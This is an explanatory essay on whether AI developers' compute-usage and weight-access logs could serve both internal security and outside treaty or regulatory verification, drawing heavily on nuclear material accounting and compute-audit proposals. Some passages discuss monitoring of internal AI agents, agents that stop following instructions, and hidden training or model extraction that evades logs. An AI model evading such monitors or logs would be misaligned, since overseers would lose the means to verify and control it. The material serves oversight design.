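# Whether one record of AI chip use and model-weight access can serve both internal security and outside verification

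## The two logs and what each user needs from them

A compute-usage log records which jobs ran on which AI chips, when, for how long and for whom. A weight-access log records every person, program or AI agent that read, copied, moved or changed a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the weights are among the most valuable files of the developer (the company that trains the model). Developers normally keep both logs to catch thieves and disloyal staff. Regulators, auditors and people who plan for AI treaties want much the same information to check that developers follow rules about what they train and how fast.

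A single record for internal security and outside verification would be cheaper than two. It would also give outsiders data that the developer has its own reasons to keep accurate. It is still unclear whether this can work, and most people who write about such records consider only one of these uses.

### What goes into each log

Staff at a developer submit their work to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and hands out chips, and the scheduler writes down what ran. Slurm, a common open-source scheduler, stores the job number, the account, the machines and the start and end times. A developer would probably add fields of its own. This entry is fictional, and so is the one after it:

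```
job             88213
submitted by    researcher 0417, pretraining team
declared type   training
chips           4,096 (data centre C, racks 11-74)
start           2026-11-12 02:14 UTC
end             2026-11-14 20:14 UTC
chip-hours      270,336
model in / out  larch-0.7 / larch-0.8
```

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 4,096 chips over 66 hours give the total in the entry. Chip-hours convert roughly into FLOP, the usual measure of a training run's size, which counts single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the job keeps it 40 percent busy, the job comes to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. California's law on frontier AI starts to apply to a model at 10^26 FLOP, which is about 250 jobs of this size.

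The system fills in most of these fields automatically, but the submitter chooses the job type, such as "training". The scheduler has data on how many chips a job occupies, but not on whether the job trains a model or answers customers' questions.

Entries in a weight-access log come from the storage system that holds the weights and from whatever controls the keys to it:

```
time          2026-11-14 20:31 UTC
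actor         AI agent eval-19, started by researcher 0102
approved by   two staff members, ticket 5520
action        copy
object        larch-0.8, complete
size          1.9 TB
from / to     weight store 2 / test cluster E
```

Seventeen minutes after the training job ended, an AI agent copied the finished model to another cluster for testing. This entry isn't suspicious, but a thief's could look almost the same, with a different destination or no ticket. Entries like these are also easy to miss among the routine ones. Every server that starts up to answer customers has to load the weights, so programs produce nearly all of the log.

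The weight-access log can also miss model theft. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out what an operator should log by asking what trace each attack would leave. Under theft of a deployed model, they list insider access to the files, leaks through side channels (such as timing), and extraction through the public interface, where a customer asks the model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. Insider access leaves an entry in a weight-access log, but extraction leaves nothing unusual there because the only program that touches the weights is the server doing its ordinary work.

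### The security team and the verifier

Companies built these logs for their own security teams. A security team's adversary is always someone other than the company itself: an outside hacker, an insider (someone who misuses authorised access against the company) or an AI agent that has stopped following its instructions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework from June 2026, asks developers to guard against threats from inside the company as well as outside.

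*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the defences of a generic AI lab, based on public documents. The lab limits outgoing bandwidth, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, issues hardware security keys, and monitors everything centrally. It also logs what its internal AI agents do, and humans review a minority of the cases in depth. The researchers assumed some of these controls, and they warn against reading the list as a description of any particular company.

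The usual yardstick for such defences dates from 2024, when Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at RAND, an American research institute. They graded a developer's security by the strongest attacker that it could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take whatever easy target they find.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
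- SL5: the operations to which the most capable of those powers give top priority.

Nevo and Lahav also co-wrote a follow-up, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. In its ranking by importance, hardware that protects weights while the model runs came fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits. The paper discloses this, and RAND had it independently reviewed for that reason.

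Those audits assess security, and in all five RAND levels the developer is the defender. A company could reach SL5 while training a model it had promised not to train.

Writers on the subject borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from theoretical computer science. The prover is the party that must show it has kept to a rule, usually the developer and sometimes the developer together with its government. The verifier is the outside party that checks, such as an auditor, a regulator or a treaty partner. The rule might cap the FLOP in one training run, or limit the share of chips that a company may use for AI research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview of the technical work, notes that each side of an international agreement would have an incentive to cheat, and that the tools for checking are not ready to deploy. The writer disclaims expertise,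 but the point about incentives hardly depends on it. A verifier has to allow for the possibility that the company keeping the log is breaking the rule.

### Field by field

| | Security team | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the user | The exact person, program or AI agent, because an inquiry starts there | Usually just the company or customer; names of staff add little |
| Job type | Background that helps odd jobs stand out | Central, and it rests on the developer's own label |
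| Chip-hours | Unexplained use on a single account | The total over every chip, with no gaps |
| Model version | Which file somebody touched | Whether a rule covers this model, and which model it came from |
| Data moved | Central: how much, and where to | Whether weights reached a site that the developer has not declared |
| Speed of alert | Minutes | Days will do for a long training run |
| Retention | Long enough to trace a break-in that comes to light late | The term of the rule, plus any dispute over it |
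| Cost of a false alarm | An hour's inquiry inside the firm | An accusation against a company or a state |

The two columns overlap a good deal in the upper rows. Both users want chip-hours and model versions, and a single well-kept entry could supply them. But a security team can get plenty of use out of a log that misses some jobs, because it is looking for unusual entries among those recorded. A verifier enforcing a cap has to worry most about the missing jobs.

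On speed they are far apart, and some arithmetic shows how far. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, the 1.9-terabyte copy in the sample entry takes about 25 minutes. In the public descriptions of lab monitoring, Carlucci and colleagues single out a delay of 30 minutes as possibly too slow for the speed at which AI agents act. It would be too slow for this copy as well. If the company throttles the outgoing link to 100 megabits a second, the same copy takes some 42 hours, and then a half-hour delay is tolerable. A breach of a training cap unfolds much more slowly. With the same assumptions about chips as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 100,000 chips for about a month. A verifier that notices in the first week can still do something about it. (A rule against some short job, such as a brief round of further training, would leave less time.)

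False alarms are harder to reconcile. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a kind of monitor that a verifier might own. The monitor measures how much current a GPU (the standard AI chip) draws, and raises an alarm when the current does not match the work the operator declared. It caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honestly declared work.

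One event is weak evidence for a rate, but taken at face value it means that a site with 10,000 GPUs and a monitor on each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. No security team could investigate that many, but it could sort them by machine and user, call a few colleagues and adjust the threshold without outsiders hearing of it. A treaty partner that reports even one alarm accuses another country of cheating. The verifier would therefore want to wait until many alarms agree, and it would have time to do so because large training runs are slow. The same data stream would then need a separate threshold and procedure for each user.

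### Three meanings of "one record"

People can mean quite different things by a single record for both uses, and a reader can accept one meaning and reject the rest.

*Shared evidence* means that both users draw on the same raw data. A meter on a power line could send its readings to both the developer's security system and the verifier's computer, and neither side would have to open the other's files.

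In a *shared ledger*, a stronger arrangement, the security team and the verifier work from the same database. Job 88213 has one entry, and both users see any correction to it. The parties then have to agree on who may read which columns, since the security team needs researcher 0417's identity and the verifier has little use for it.

With a *shared keeper*, one party decides who may add to, amend or delete from the record for both uses. Whether the keeper is shared does not depend on whether the database is. One office could keep two separate ledgers, or two rival parties could each hold a full copy of a single ledger so that neither could alter it unnoticed. Nuclear inspection, the main precedent, combines these arrangements because inspectors audit the plant operator's books and also take their own measurements.

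Recent events at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate how the meanings differ in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, were beginning to receive access close to an employee's. It also lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them rested on redacted material.

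In that case, the evidence was shared and the developer kept it. METR was measuring the pace of research, not looking for a breach, so the case is only a partial guide. But a verifier in the same position could be satisfied by the evidence and still have very little to show anyone else.

### Who asks for such records in December 2026

The four American demands that come up most often are a state law, an open letter, a chief executive's proposal and an export rule. None of them requires keeping either log in its main terms, though the export rule comes closest.

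The state law is California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires neither a compute-usage log nor a weight-access log. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights as such counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

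Even so, the law depends on records it doesn't require. A developer has to add up its own compute to know whether a model has passed 10^26 FLOP. The summaries are also hard for outsiders to check. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in the public record as responsible for producing them.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools that would make it possible to deliberately pace automated AI development. Such tools would very likely need usage records, but the employees asked only for the tools, and their letter does not oblige anyone to keep records.

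In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to take in embedded evaluators, outside teams with ongoing, employee-like access who would verify safety commitments and report incidents (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

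The five headings do not include a duty to keep logs, though an evaluator with an employee's access could presumably read whatever logs the company has. A speed limit would be hard to enforce without usage records. The job type and model version would matter most, since the verifier would want to know which model was helping to build which. Amodei wants a federal bill to set a minimum standard and opposes broad limits on state law, so states could add their own logging duty if Congress followed his wishes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, agrees with him about state law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) would allow only the narrowest federal override.

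Voluntary steps have gone further towards usage records than any of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, one of three measures that it wants embedded evaluators to monitor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, more directly calls for regular reports of compute by type of use, checked by outside auditors. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

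The export rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is legally binding. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator can hardly know whether it needs a licence without a record of which customers used how much computing, so in practice the rule creates a need for the identity and chip-hour fields of a compute-usage log. The verifier does need to know something about the user here, at least the customer's nationality. Because the licence requirement depends on computing power, it gives an operator no comparable reason to keep a weight-access log.

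Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings, even though the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

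## What nuclear accounting shows about sharing a record

Nuclear regulators wrote standards of this kind decades ago. A plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium keeps accounts of it so that nobody can steal any unnoticed. Its government uses the same accounts to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the state has not put the material into weapons. Here the state is the prover and the IAEA is the verifier. The agency calls its inspectors' work "safeguards" and the plant's own protection "security", but in some countries "safeguards" means security, which causes much confusion.

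### Closing the books at a plutonium plant

The operator first divides the plant into one or more balance areas. A balance area can be a room, a building or the whole plant, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and take stock of what is inside. Most plants have only one, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008).

Staff enter each movement across the boundary in the accounts. At intervals, normally once a year, they also measure what is actually there, and this is the physical inventory. The difference between the stock implied by the accounts and the stock they find is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

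MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A fictional plutonium plant might have these figures:

```
PB   stock at the last inventory    100.0 kg
X    received since then             40.0 kg
Y    shipped out since then          35.0 kg
     stock there should be          105.0 kg
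PE   stock measured now             104.7 kg
MUF                                   0.3 kg
```

Some of the gap may have arisen before the material reached the plant. The plant records each delivery at the sender's weight, then weighs it. If it measures 39.8 kg instead of 40, staff enter the 0.2 kg separately as a shipper/receiver difference, and the MUF falls to 0.1 kg. The IAEA also matches each shipment against the corresponding receipt, so a false figure for a transfer has to agree with the other party's report to pass this check.

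Even if the delivery figure was accurate and the plant really is 0.3 kg short, that is weak evidence of theft. Plutonium collects in pipes, ducts and the cracks of equipment, where it looks like missing material until someone measures it. Every weighing and chemical analysis also has some error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected standard deviation of 0.5 percent for a material balance at a plant making plutonium fuel. That is about 0.5 kg on 105 kg, or 0.2 kg on the 40 kg received, so a gap of 0.3 kg is unremarkable either way.

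The gap in the example is also far below the amount that inspectors look for. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. For plutonium this is 8 kg, about 27 times the gap.

Because a thief could take just 0.3 kg in every period, inspectors add up the MUF over successive balances. After 27 periods the thief would have 8.1 kg. If the measurement errors were random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg each time, the standard deviation of the total would be only about 2.6 kg, and the loss would be noticeable. But a scale that always reads slightly low would undermine this test, because its errors would add up in the same way as the thefts. The test would also be slow, since 27 periods would take 27 years with yearly inventories.

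The problem is worse at larger plants. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel has an expected error of 1 percent, so if 800 kg pass through in a year, one standard deviation is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. One remedy is to close the balance much more often, using data that the operator supplies almost in real time. Where the material consists of separate objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies in a reactor, staff can count them. The MUF should then be exactly zero, and any other result means a mistake or a loss.

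Security teams worry about much smaller amounts. Williams (2014), in *On the Importance of MC&A to Nuclear Security*, writes that losing control of 500 grams of plutonium would be a cause for alarm, and the theft of a single gram a cause for concern. Williams used to lead material accounting inspections for the American nuclear regulator. A material balance with an error of half a kilogram can't reveal the loss of one gram, so a plant that needs to detect such small losses must use another method as well.

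### Two uses compared

Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, set the two uses of nuclear accounts side by side. Larsen wrote from the IAEA, and Crawford and Gibbs from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Their main contrasts are these:

| | Plant security | International inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A criminal, terrorist or insider acting without the state's authority | The state |
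| Amount that matters | Grams | A significant quantity |
| Detection | Prompt enough for guards to respond | Within months |
| Balance areas | Many and small | Few and large, sometimes a whole site |
| Method | Accounting together with physical controls | Mainly accounting, with some seals and cameras |
| After a discrepancy | The plant looks for the material and recovers it | The IAEA reports on what the state has done |

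How quickly inspectors must detect diverted material depends on how long the state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A weapons programme is complicated and expensive, and Larsen and colleagues say that timely detection for the IAEA is a matter of months. A plant's guards have much less time to stop a thief. Williams wants accounts that can confirm a theft within a few hours, and physical controls that can catch the attempt before the material leaves the site.

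Larsen and colleagues see perhaps the biggest difference in the physical controls. A plant that takes security seriously never leaves one person alone with the material. It has different people perform and record each job, and it checks everyone for radiation as they leave. It also checks individual containers between inventories. The IAEA left this kind of control to states from the outset, so its inspectors have seals and cameras but not a plant's layers of defence against thieves.

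Controls can't replace the accounts, though. *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System* (West, 2018), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical plant with the best guards and fences in the world. When the staff pass the checkpoint and drive home at the end of a shift, the guards may be unable to tell whether anyone took nuclear material with them, and only the accounts can settle the question.

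Large balance areas save the IAEA work because inspectors check a sample of containers, and the sample they need grows much more slowly than the stock. Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 containers are faulty and an inspector wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspector needs to check 57. If the plant divides the containers into ten areas of 100 and the inspector wants the same assurance about each area, the number rises to 45 per area, or 450 in all. The extra checks show which area has the problem, which the plant's security team needs to know because it has to find the material. The IAEA doesn't respond to thefts, so it has less need for that detail.

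Larsen and colleagues conclude that a system built for security will supply most of what a state needs for international reporting, but a system built only for reporting will typically fail to meet domestic security goals. They add that some states wrongly assume their nuclear material is secure because it is under international inspection.

They argue from the design of the two systems and give no data on how plants perform. Williams's experience supports their argument. By her account, only a few states had accounting good enough for security, and those states generally wrote separate rules for the two purposes. The security rules required up-to-date records of each item and its location, while the rules for international inspection were based on batches and annual reports. Programmes in her middle category concentrated on the inspection rules, and she thought these programmes would need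 improvement before they could protect the material. She sees no conflict between the two uses, since better security accounts can only help to detect diversion by the state.

The official guidance also favours one system. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (NSS 25-G, 2015), a voluntary guide, advises plants to design their accounting to meet both their inspection obligations and their security goals. These goals include detecting the loss of a single item, whether a thief takes everything at once or a little at a time. Much of the guide deals with insiders, who may include the accountants or guards. It recommends that the accounting manager be independent of the departments that handle the material, and that one person weigh a container and another enter the weight. Guards should need the accounting department's permission to open the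 accounts, and accountants should need the guards' permission to touch the alarms.

The asymmetry comes from work on nuclear material, not AI, but it suggests that extending a developer's security logs for verification would be better than starting with a regulator's form and relying on it to protect the weights. But a nuclear security system begins with a full inventory, because material could go missing from any part of the stock, and this is largely why its data also suit an inspector. A developer's security team can manage with an incomplete log, so the nuclear result would apply to AI only if the developer also accounted for every chip.

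The asymmetry also applies to data and procedures. Even an excellent security system belongs to the party under inspection, so the IAEA needs some reason to trust its output.

### How inspectors use accounts they don't trust

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires each state to run a national accounting system for nuclear material, and it requires the IAEA to make full use of that system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily. Verification must also include independent measurements and observations by the agency, so inspectors start from the state's accounts and check them against their own evidence.

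At the fictional plant, an inspector would first calculate from the records and shipping documents how much plutonium should be there, which is 105 kg. The inspector would then compare the plant's list of containers with the containers on the shelves, pick some at random, and weigh them or measure their radiation. The IAEA may bring its own equipment and take duplicates of the plant's samples for analysis. It may also watch the plant calibrate its instruments and have it measure reference samples whose contents the agency knows. At the end, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each balance area and how accurate that figure is.

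Seals save a lot of repeat work. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can measure the fuel in a running core. If the agency's seal has been on the core since the last check and is still intact, the inspector can rely on the earlier measurement and the operator's list until the core next opens. The seal helps the inspector find out if somebody has opened the core, but it doesn't prevent them from opening it.

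INFCIRC/153 limits the inspectors in several ways:

- On routine inspections they may visit only agreed points in the plant and see the required records.
- They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced.
- At a reactor, routine inspection may take up no more than a sixth of one person's working year.
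- States report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, so an entry can be two months old when it reaches the agency.

No security team could work with data that old, but the IAEA can tolerate it because most of its deadlines are measured in months. The agency also has to keep what it learns confidential.

A state that keeps better nuclear accounts can face lighter inspections. When the IAEA decides how often and how closely to inspect, it must consider how effective the national accounting system is, how independent plant operators are of that system, how promptly the state reports, and how well its reports agree with the agency's own findings. The prospect of lighter inspections gives operators a reason to improve a record they keep partly for somebody else, and an AI agreement could offer the same incentive.

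### Instruments that both sides use

Two sets of instruments in one plant are expensive, and operators have sometimes shared theirs with the agency. When they share a scale or camera, the operator and the agency rely on the same evidence.

Sharing data with inspectors can disrupt a plant's work, according to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008). Inspectors have to authenticate the data, which means making sure that it comes from the right instrument and that nobody has altered it. To do so, they need direct physical and electronic access to the equipment, and the operator's own access has to be severely limited.

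According to IAEA slides on joint use, the agency must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The other party may have to wait for the data, and may never see some of it. The slides also state that without proper authentication, there is no way to know whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's equipment.

An arrangement that makes an instrument's readings trustworthy enough for an inspector may delay them too long to be useful to a security team.

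Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, on a way round this. Their Enhanced Data Authentication System leaves the operator's instrument and data line in place. A small device taps the line, preferably close to the sensor, and sends an encrypted copy of the data to the inspector. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, a paper on the prototype, the inspector must be confident that the copy is true and complete, and the operator must be sure that the tap poses no unacceptable risk to the plant.

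*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes the partners' trial of the system at the Springfields nuclear fuel factory in England. They planned one prototype for a barcode scanner and another for a weighing scale, so that together the copies would show which container was on the scale and how much it weighed.

Thomas and colleagues present the system as a complement to instruments that the inspectors own. A faithful copy of a reading doesn't help if the operator has tampered with the scale or put the wrong container on it. The tap rules out changes to the data after the branch point, but inspectors still need their own measurements to deal with anything that happens before it.

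### One ledger with several users

The United States has gone further and built a shared ledger. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, or NMMSS, is the national database of nuclear material, with roots in the accounts of the Manhattan Project. Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, list four uses for its data on government-owned material:

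- controlling and protecting the material at home
- deciding who gets it
- tracking its value as a government asset
- reporting to the IAEA and to trading partners

Each government site has its own accounting system and uses it to prepare reports for NMMSS, instead of working in the NMMSS database directly. Software checks the reports for errors such as wrong codes. Analysts then check them by hand and call the site when they find a discrepancy. They also periodically reconcile the accounts with the site's physical inventory. NMMSS handles more than half a million records a year and produces nearly ten thousand reports from them.

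Different users see different parts of the ledger. The IAEA receives monthly figures on imports and exports, and fuller reports on the few sites it has selected for inspection. Trading partners receive reports, under 24 agreements, on material that came with a promise of peaceful use. American officials can use the ledger for planning and budgeting. When a site corrects an entry, the correction can reach all these reports without several offices having to make it separately.

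NMMSS is good evidence that one ledger can serve users who want different things, but weaker evidence about verification between rivals. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state and accepts inspection voluntarily. Rubenstone and colleagues counted four commercial sites under limited inspection and one government site under full inspection when they wrote. An error or a lie in the records of other sites would not put the country in breach of a promise to have no weapons. The American government, whose claims are being checked, also keeps the ledger and produces the reports, so the IAEA has to make its own measurements, as it does elsewhere.

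Security work that depends on speed happens mostly at the sites, because analysts in a national office who wait for reports and then telephone about discrepancies could hardly stop a theft in progress. NMMSS therefore has two levels, with detailed local records for the people guarding the material and a central ledger of reports for everyone else. Rubenstone and colleagues also report that some sites still fill in electronic versions of old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype, and that the software has grown piecemeal over many years.

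### Sites that were not in the accounts

A material balance covers only what is inside its boundary. If the state in the example had a second, undeclared plutonium plant, the first plant's MUF would still be 0.3 kg.

The main weakness of the early system was that inspectors checked whether a state's declarations were correct but not whether they were complete. INFCIRC/153 covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but the IAEA says inspections focused on material at declared sites until the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led to reforms in the 1990s. Iraq is the best-known case. After these discoveries, inspectors also had to ask whether declarations were complete.

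In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2 to improve its ability to answer that question. Some of the measures fell within the agency's existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Under this supplementary agreement, states supply more information, for instance about uranium mines, and give inspectors more access. The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements in force. It first reached that conclusion for a state in 1999. The agency says it still cannot offer absolute assurance.

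A state can also do undeclared work at a declared site. It might put undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, let it turn into plutonium and take it out. Neither material would appear in the accounts, so the declared fuel could still balance. The IAEA looks for this separately from the removal of declared material and activity at hidden sites. The closest AI equivalent is probably an undeclared training job on declared chips.

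### What an AI record would have to reproduce

The first requirement is a physical inventory. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre much as one counts fuel assemblies, and a missing chip should have an explanation. Chip-hours are harder because nobody can store them. An hour in which a chip sits idle is gone, so compute accounting has to compare the declared jobs with the work that the known chips could have done. (Weights raise a different problem, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.)

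The parties would also need to agree on a significant quantity and a margin of error, and large developers would have the same problem as large plutonium plants. A company with a million chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second as in the sample job in section 1, would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. An error of 1 percent would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide a training run above California's threshold.

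The nuclear remedies would help. If the company closed its balance every month for each block of 100,000 chips, a 1 percent gap would be only about 10^24 FLOP. A cheat could still spread a run thinly over many blocks and months, so the verifier would have to add up the gaps across them, as the IAEA does.

Records of transfers need a second source to check them against. In nuclear accounting, both the sender and the receiver record each shipment. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company could likewise report the chip-hours independently. A developer that owns its data centres has no such counterpart for its internal jobs, which may well be the ones a verifier cares about most. Someone else would have to measure activity there, perhaps with a tap on the power meter that sends the verifier a protected copy of the readings without changing the security team's live feed.

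NSS 25-G's rule about independent accountants would apply fairly directly to AI companies. The people who keep the compute-usage log shouldn't report to the researchers whose jobs it records, and whoever labels a job as "training" or "testing" shouldn't be the only one to check the label. This would protect the company against its own staff, but it would do much less against cheating by the company's leaders. To guard against that, the verifier would need the right to take its own measurements, apply its own seals and control the software on any instrument it relied on.

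The two users would also need different levels of detail. If the record followed the nuclear model, the security team would see every job and every access to the weights as it happened. The verifier would receive totals for larger areas at longer intervals, and would have the right to pick entries at random and trace them back to the original data.

Finally, someone would have to look for unlisted data centres and have the legal right to visit them. The IAEA's member states approved the Additional Protocol 25 years after INFCIRC/153, and only after the agency had learned that its accounts could balance while a state hid a programme elsewhere.

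## Auditing the developer's own log

The simplest way to give AI developers something similar to the accounts kept for nuclear material is to let each developer keep a full log for its own purposes and have outsiders audit it. The developer and the auditors would then use the same record.

A small research group, the AI Futures Project, has developed the idea in the most detail. In August 2026 its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that outside auditors with extensive internal access check how American companies divide their compute. In November the group's Lifland named the resulting reports "verified compute allocation disclosures". A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could produce them. The group wants to slow AI development. Its members don't propose also using the log to catch thieves, so the case for a shared log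 has to combine their plan with arguments from elsewhere.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

In an earlier version, the companies that rent out chips would have kept the record. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies protect the models on their machines, keep records of customers' use, verify what customers were doing and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules. The same company would have guarded the weights and supplied the regulator's evidence.

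Much of that evidence already existed. Cloud companies collect data on their customers' jobs for billing and for running the service, and Heim and colleagues thought the companies could probably use it to recognise a large training run and measure its compute. The companies would have needed access to a customer's code and data to learn which data the customer had trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. The United States had begun to require some record keeping on foreign customers under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

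The plan works best when the cloud company and the developer are separate. In 2024, some leading developers already ran their own data centres or had an exclusive partner. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover these cases too, so that no company could avoid them by classing its own use as internal. But a company that reports on its own use both keeps the record and relies on it to prove its claims, so somebody else has to check the log.

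### From job log to published figures

Compute suits an audit because it is countable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

Dean and Larsen start with a database that accounts for all the company's compute. Every job gets an entry with the user, the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

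- **Research and development:** the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents that the job started in turn.
- **Inference**, which means running a finished model, for customers or for staff: the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and whether the results feed into training.
- **Monitoring:** the model, the tokens and the jobs it was watching.

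For inference and monitoring, the company would also keep transcripts, except of data that it has promised not to retain.

This is far more than a regulator would need to enforce a cap on single training runs. Lifland argues that delaying only the training runs would let research improvements accumulate, and that AI could then advance suddenly once someone approved the next run. To slow the research itself, a regulator has to limit many smaller jobs, so the log must cover those too.

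The company then converts the hours of its different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The ratio it chooses can change the result substantially. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 50,000 newer chips. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50 percent of its compute. If each counts as three, research takes 60 percent. Either ratio could be defensible, because a new chip may be three times as fast at one task and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its ratios so that outsiders can at least redo the calculation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that without a standard method, it remains unsettled which activities to count and how to report them. The only public guidelines it found came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association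 of large technology companies.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen use the term for anything that makes AI more capable, even if its main purpose is safety. They admit they can't define it precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the jobs that don't count as capabilities work to advance capabilities much.

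In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a way to avoid drawing that line. Companies would set aside a minimum share of compute for safety research and, with some exceptions, publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities work would be paying for research that its rivals could read, and the auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published everything. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them.

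The last step is to estimate idle compute, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work. Logged hours plus idle hours should equal the hours the chips could have worked. If the company counts every unlogged hour as idle, the totals always match, and a hidden job looks the same as a broken machine. Someone therefore has to measure idle time separately, for instance from repair records.

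Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer data that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable.

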